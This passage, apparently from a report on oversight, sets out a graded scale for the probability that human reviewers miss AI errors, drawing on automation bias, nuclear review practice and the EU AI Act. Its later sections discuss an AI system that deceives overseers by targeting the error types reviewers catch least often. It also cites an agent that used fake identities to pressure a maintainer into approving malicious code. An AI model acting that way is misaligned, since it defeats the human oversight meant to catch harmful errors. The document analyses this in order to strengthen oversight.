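It is less clear that time reduces misjudgement. Stein expects reviewers to learn over months that the AI is usually right, and to check less as a result. Long documents also make it tempting to accept the AI's summary, and each member of a team may assume that a colleague has checked it. Written reasons offer little protection if reviewers copy them from the AI.

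Most of Stein's evidence comes from work that is faster than nuclear regulation. In a simulator, some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, though they had said they wouldn't. In 2003, crews operating Patriot missiles shot down a British and a US aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. A later analysis attributed this to unwarranted trust in the system, and to the training and culture that led to that trust. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear regulation is limited because this use of AI is still new.

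For a slow expert review, a modeller can therefore remove the allowance for lack of time, but has no basis for assuming a low probability of misjudgement until someone measures it. Stein recommends that a qualified person judge the most safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's output, and that organisations track how many deliberately inserted errors reviewers detect. Judging the findings first should make reviewers less likely to miss errors, and tracking detections would show whether it has.

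### A graded scale

The scale below is a proposal inferred from these conventions and experiments, not an established standard. A modeller would apply it separately to each type of error.

| What the organisation can show | Miss probability to assume |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can't see the error or can't stop it in time | 1 |
| The reviewer can see and stop it, but nobody has measured how often | 0.5 |
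| Reviewers have taken a test with planted errors of this type | 1 minus the lower 95% confidence limit of the catch rate, but not below 0.1 |
| The test supports a lower miss probability, and the review also meets conditions like HSE's for safety alarms | The tested value, but not below 0.01 |

The first row covers agent actions that take effect before anyone can intervene, documents that never appear on the screen, and cases the filter doesn't send to a person. The reviewer's experience and motivation make no difference in these situations. Suppose 5 of the 20 daily errors in the running case leave no trace on the reviewer's screen. With a miss probability of 1 for those and 0.5 for the other 15, the model predicts 12.5 missed errors a day.

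The value of 0.5 for unmeasured review is close to the 0.54 and 0.61 in the running case. It also matches THERP's value for a second checker, and the NRC's guidance describes it as often appropriate for a rough estimate. It isn't especially pessimistic, since Anthropic's paid testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands in their permission prompts. A modeller who knows of worse results on similar work should use those instead.

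A measured catch rate deserves more credit than an unmeasured one, but reviewers can do well on a small test by luck. If they catch 26 of 40 planted errors, the measured rate is 0.65 and its lower 95% limit is about 0.51. With 20 real errors a day, using the lower limit in the risk model gives 9.8 missed errors a day instead of 7. If they catch 227 of 350, the measured rate is still 0.65, but the lower limit rises to 0.60 and the modelled number of missed errors falls to about 8. It falls because the larger test gives stronger evidence, even though the reviewers are no better. Using the lower limit therefore gives an organisation with good reviewers a reason to test them more.

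The limit of 0.1 follows HSE's treatment of ordinary safety alarms. Catching all 299 planted errors would support a miss probability of 0.01, but a month of testing could easily pass without a rare event that disables the whole review, such as a software update that hides part of every file. The extra conditions make such events less likely.

The model should also subtract from the credit any harm that reviewers cause by stopping correct decisions.

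### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. According to Gaube and colleagues, the purpose is to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

Assigning people to oversee an AI system doesn't show how many errors they catch. Gaube and colleagues set no minimum catch rate in their definition of effective oversight, and they warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. A risk model therefore shouldn't treat compliance with a duty to provide oversight as evidence that overseers are unlikely to miss errors.

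In its more specific guidance for plants, HSE gives a typical and a best failure probability for operators, and expects companies that rely heavily on an operator's response to verify that person's performance. A regulator of AI systems could adopt a similar rule, although a failure probability of 0.1 would be too low for most of the review tasks in the experiments.

### Objections to giving a number

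One objection is that any figure suggests more precision than the evidence supports. The 0.5 is a judgement, like EPRI's limits, and Presley and colleagues warn against letting an arbitrary limit determine a decision. But leaving out a figure for human review doesn't avoid the problem, because it means either ignoring the reviewers or assuming that they catch everything.

EPRI suggests a better approach, which is to find the value at which the decision would change and then check whether it is plausible. Suppose the organisation in the running case can tolerate 4 wrong decisions a day. It then needs a miss probability of 0.2 or lower, but the plausible range with the filter is 0.30 to 0.78, so review isn't enough anywhere in that range. If the organisation can tolerate 17, review is enough across the whole range. The exact miss probability matters only if the tolerance is between 6 and 16,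 and in that case the organisation should test its reviewers before it decides.

Choosing a pessimistic number to be safe also has a drawback. Kolaczkowski and colleagues point out that inflated error probabilities can direct attention to the wrong part of a plant. Similarly, an organisation that assumed its reviewers caught nothing might spend its whole budget on a better filter when blind review would have prevented more harm.

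Credit should expire, which answers the objection that AI models change too fast for any measurement to last. When the organisation replaces the model, it can return to 0.5 until reviewers have taken a new test with errors typical of the new model. If reviewers catch 65% of the planted errors, a test with about 40 of them is enough to support a value slightly better than 0.5. Reviewers change as well, and Stein warns that the quality of oversight when a system is introduced may not predict its quality two years later, so credit should also expire after a fixed period, even if the model stays the same.

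Deliberate deception by the AI is the most serious objection, because a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes assumes that the errors don't adapt to the reviewer. In an earlier example, reviewers caught 18 of 20 wrong amounts but only 8 of 20 misread dates. A deceptive AI system would misread dates, so the modeller should use the result for the type of error that reviewers catch least often, not the average. The lower confidence limit for 8 out of 20 is about 0.22, which gives an assumed miss probability of 0.78. Even that may be too optimistic, since the AI could find a type of error that nobody tested. If a system might deceive its overseers, the organisation should have specialists design errors to get past the reviewers, and give no credit for protection against deception until they have tried.

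People sometimes stop a deceptive agent. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent used fake identities to try to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, and the maintainer rejected it. But one catch in one attempt is compatible with a catch rate as low as 5%.

Finally, credit for human review could encourage organisations to hire people who only click "approve", and a flat 0.5 for any human involvement would do so. Under the graded scale, the organisation first has to show that reviewers can see the error and have time to act, and its own logs can disprove this. For example, it gets no credit for a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim. Someone outside the review team should choose the planted errors, because a manager who needs a good result has an incentive to pick easy ones.

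Naming the person responsible for each judgement may also help, though a signature alone is evidence only that someone followed the procedure. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while having to follow a procedure didn't have the same effect.
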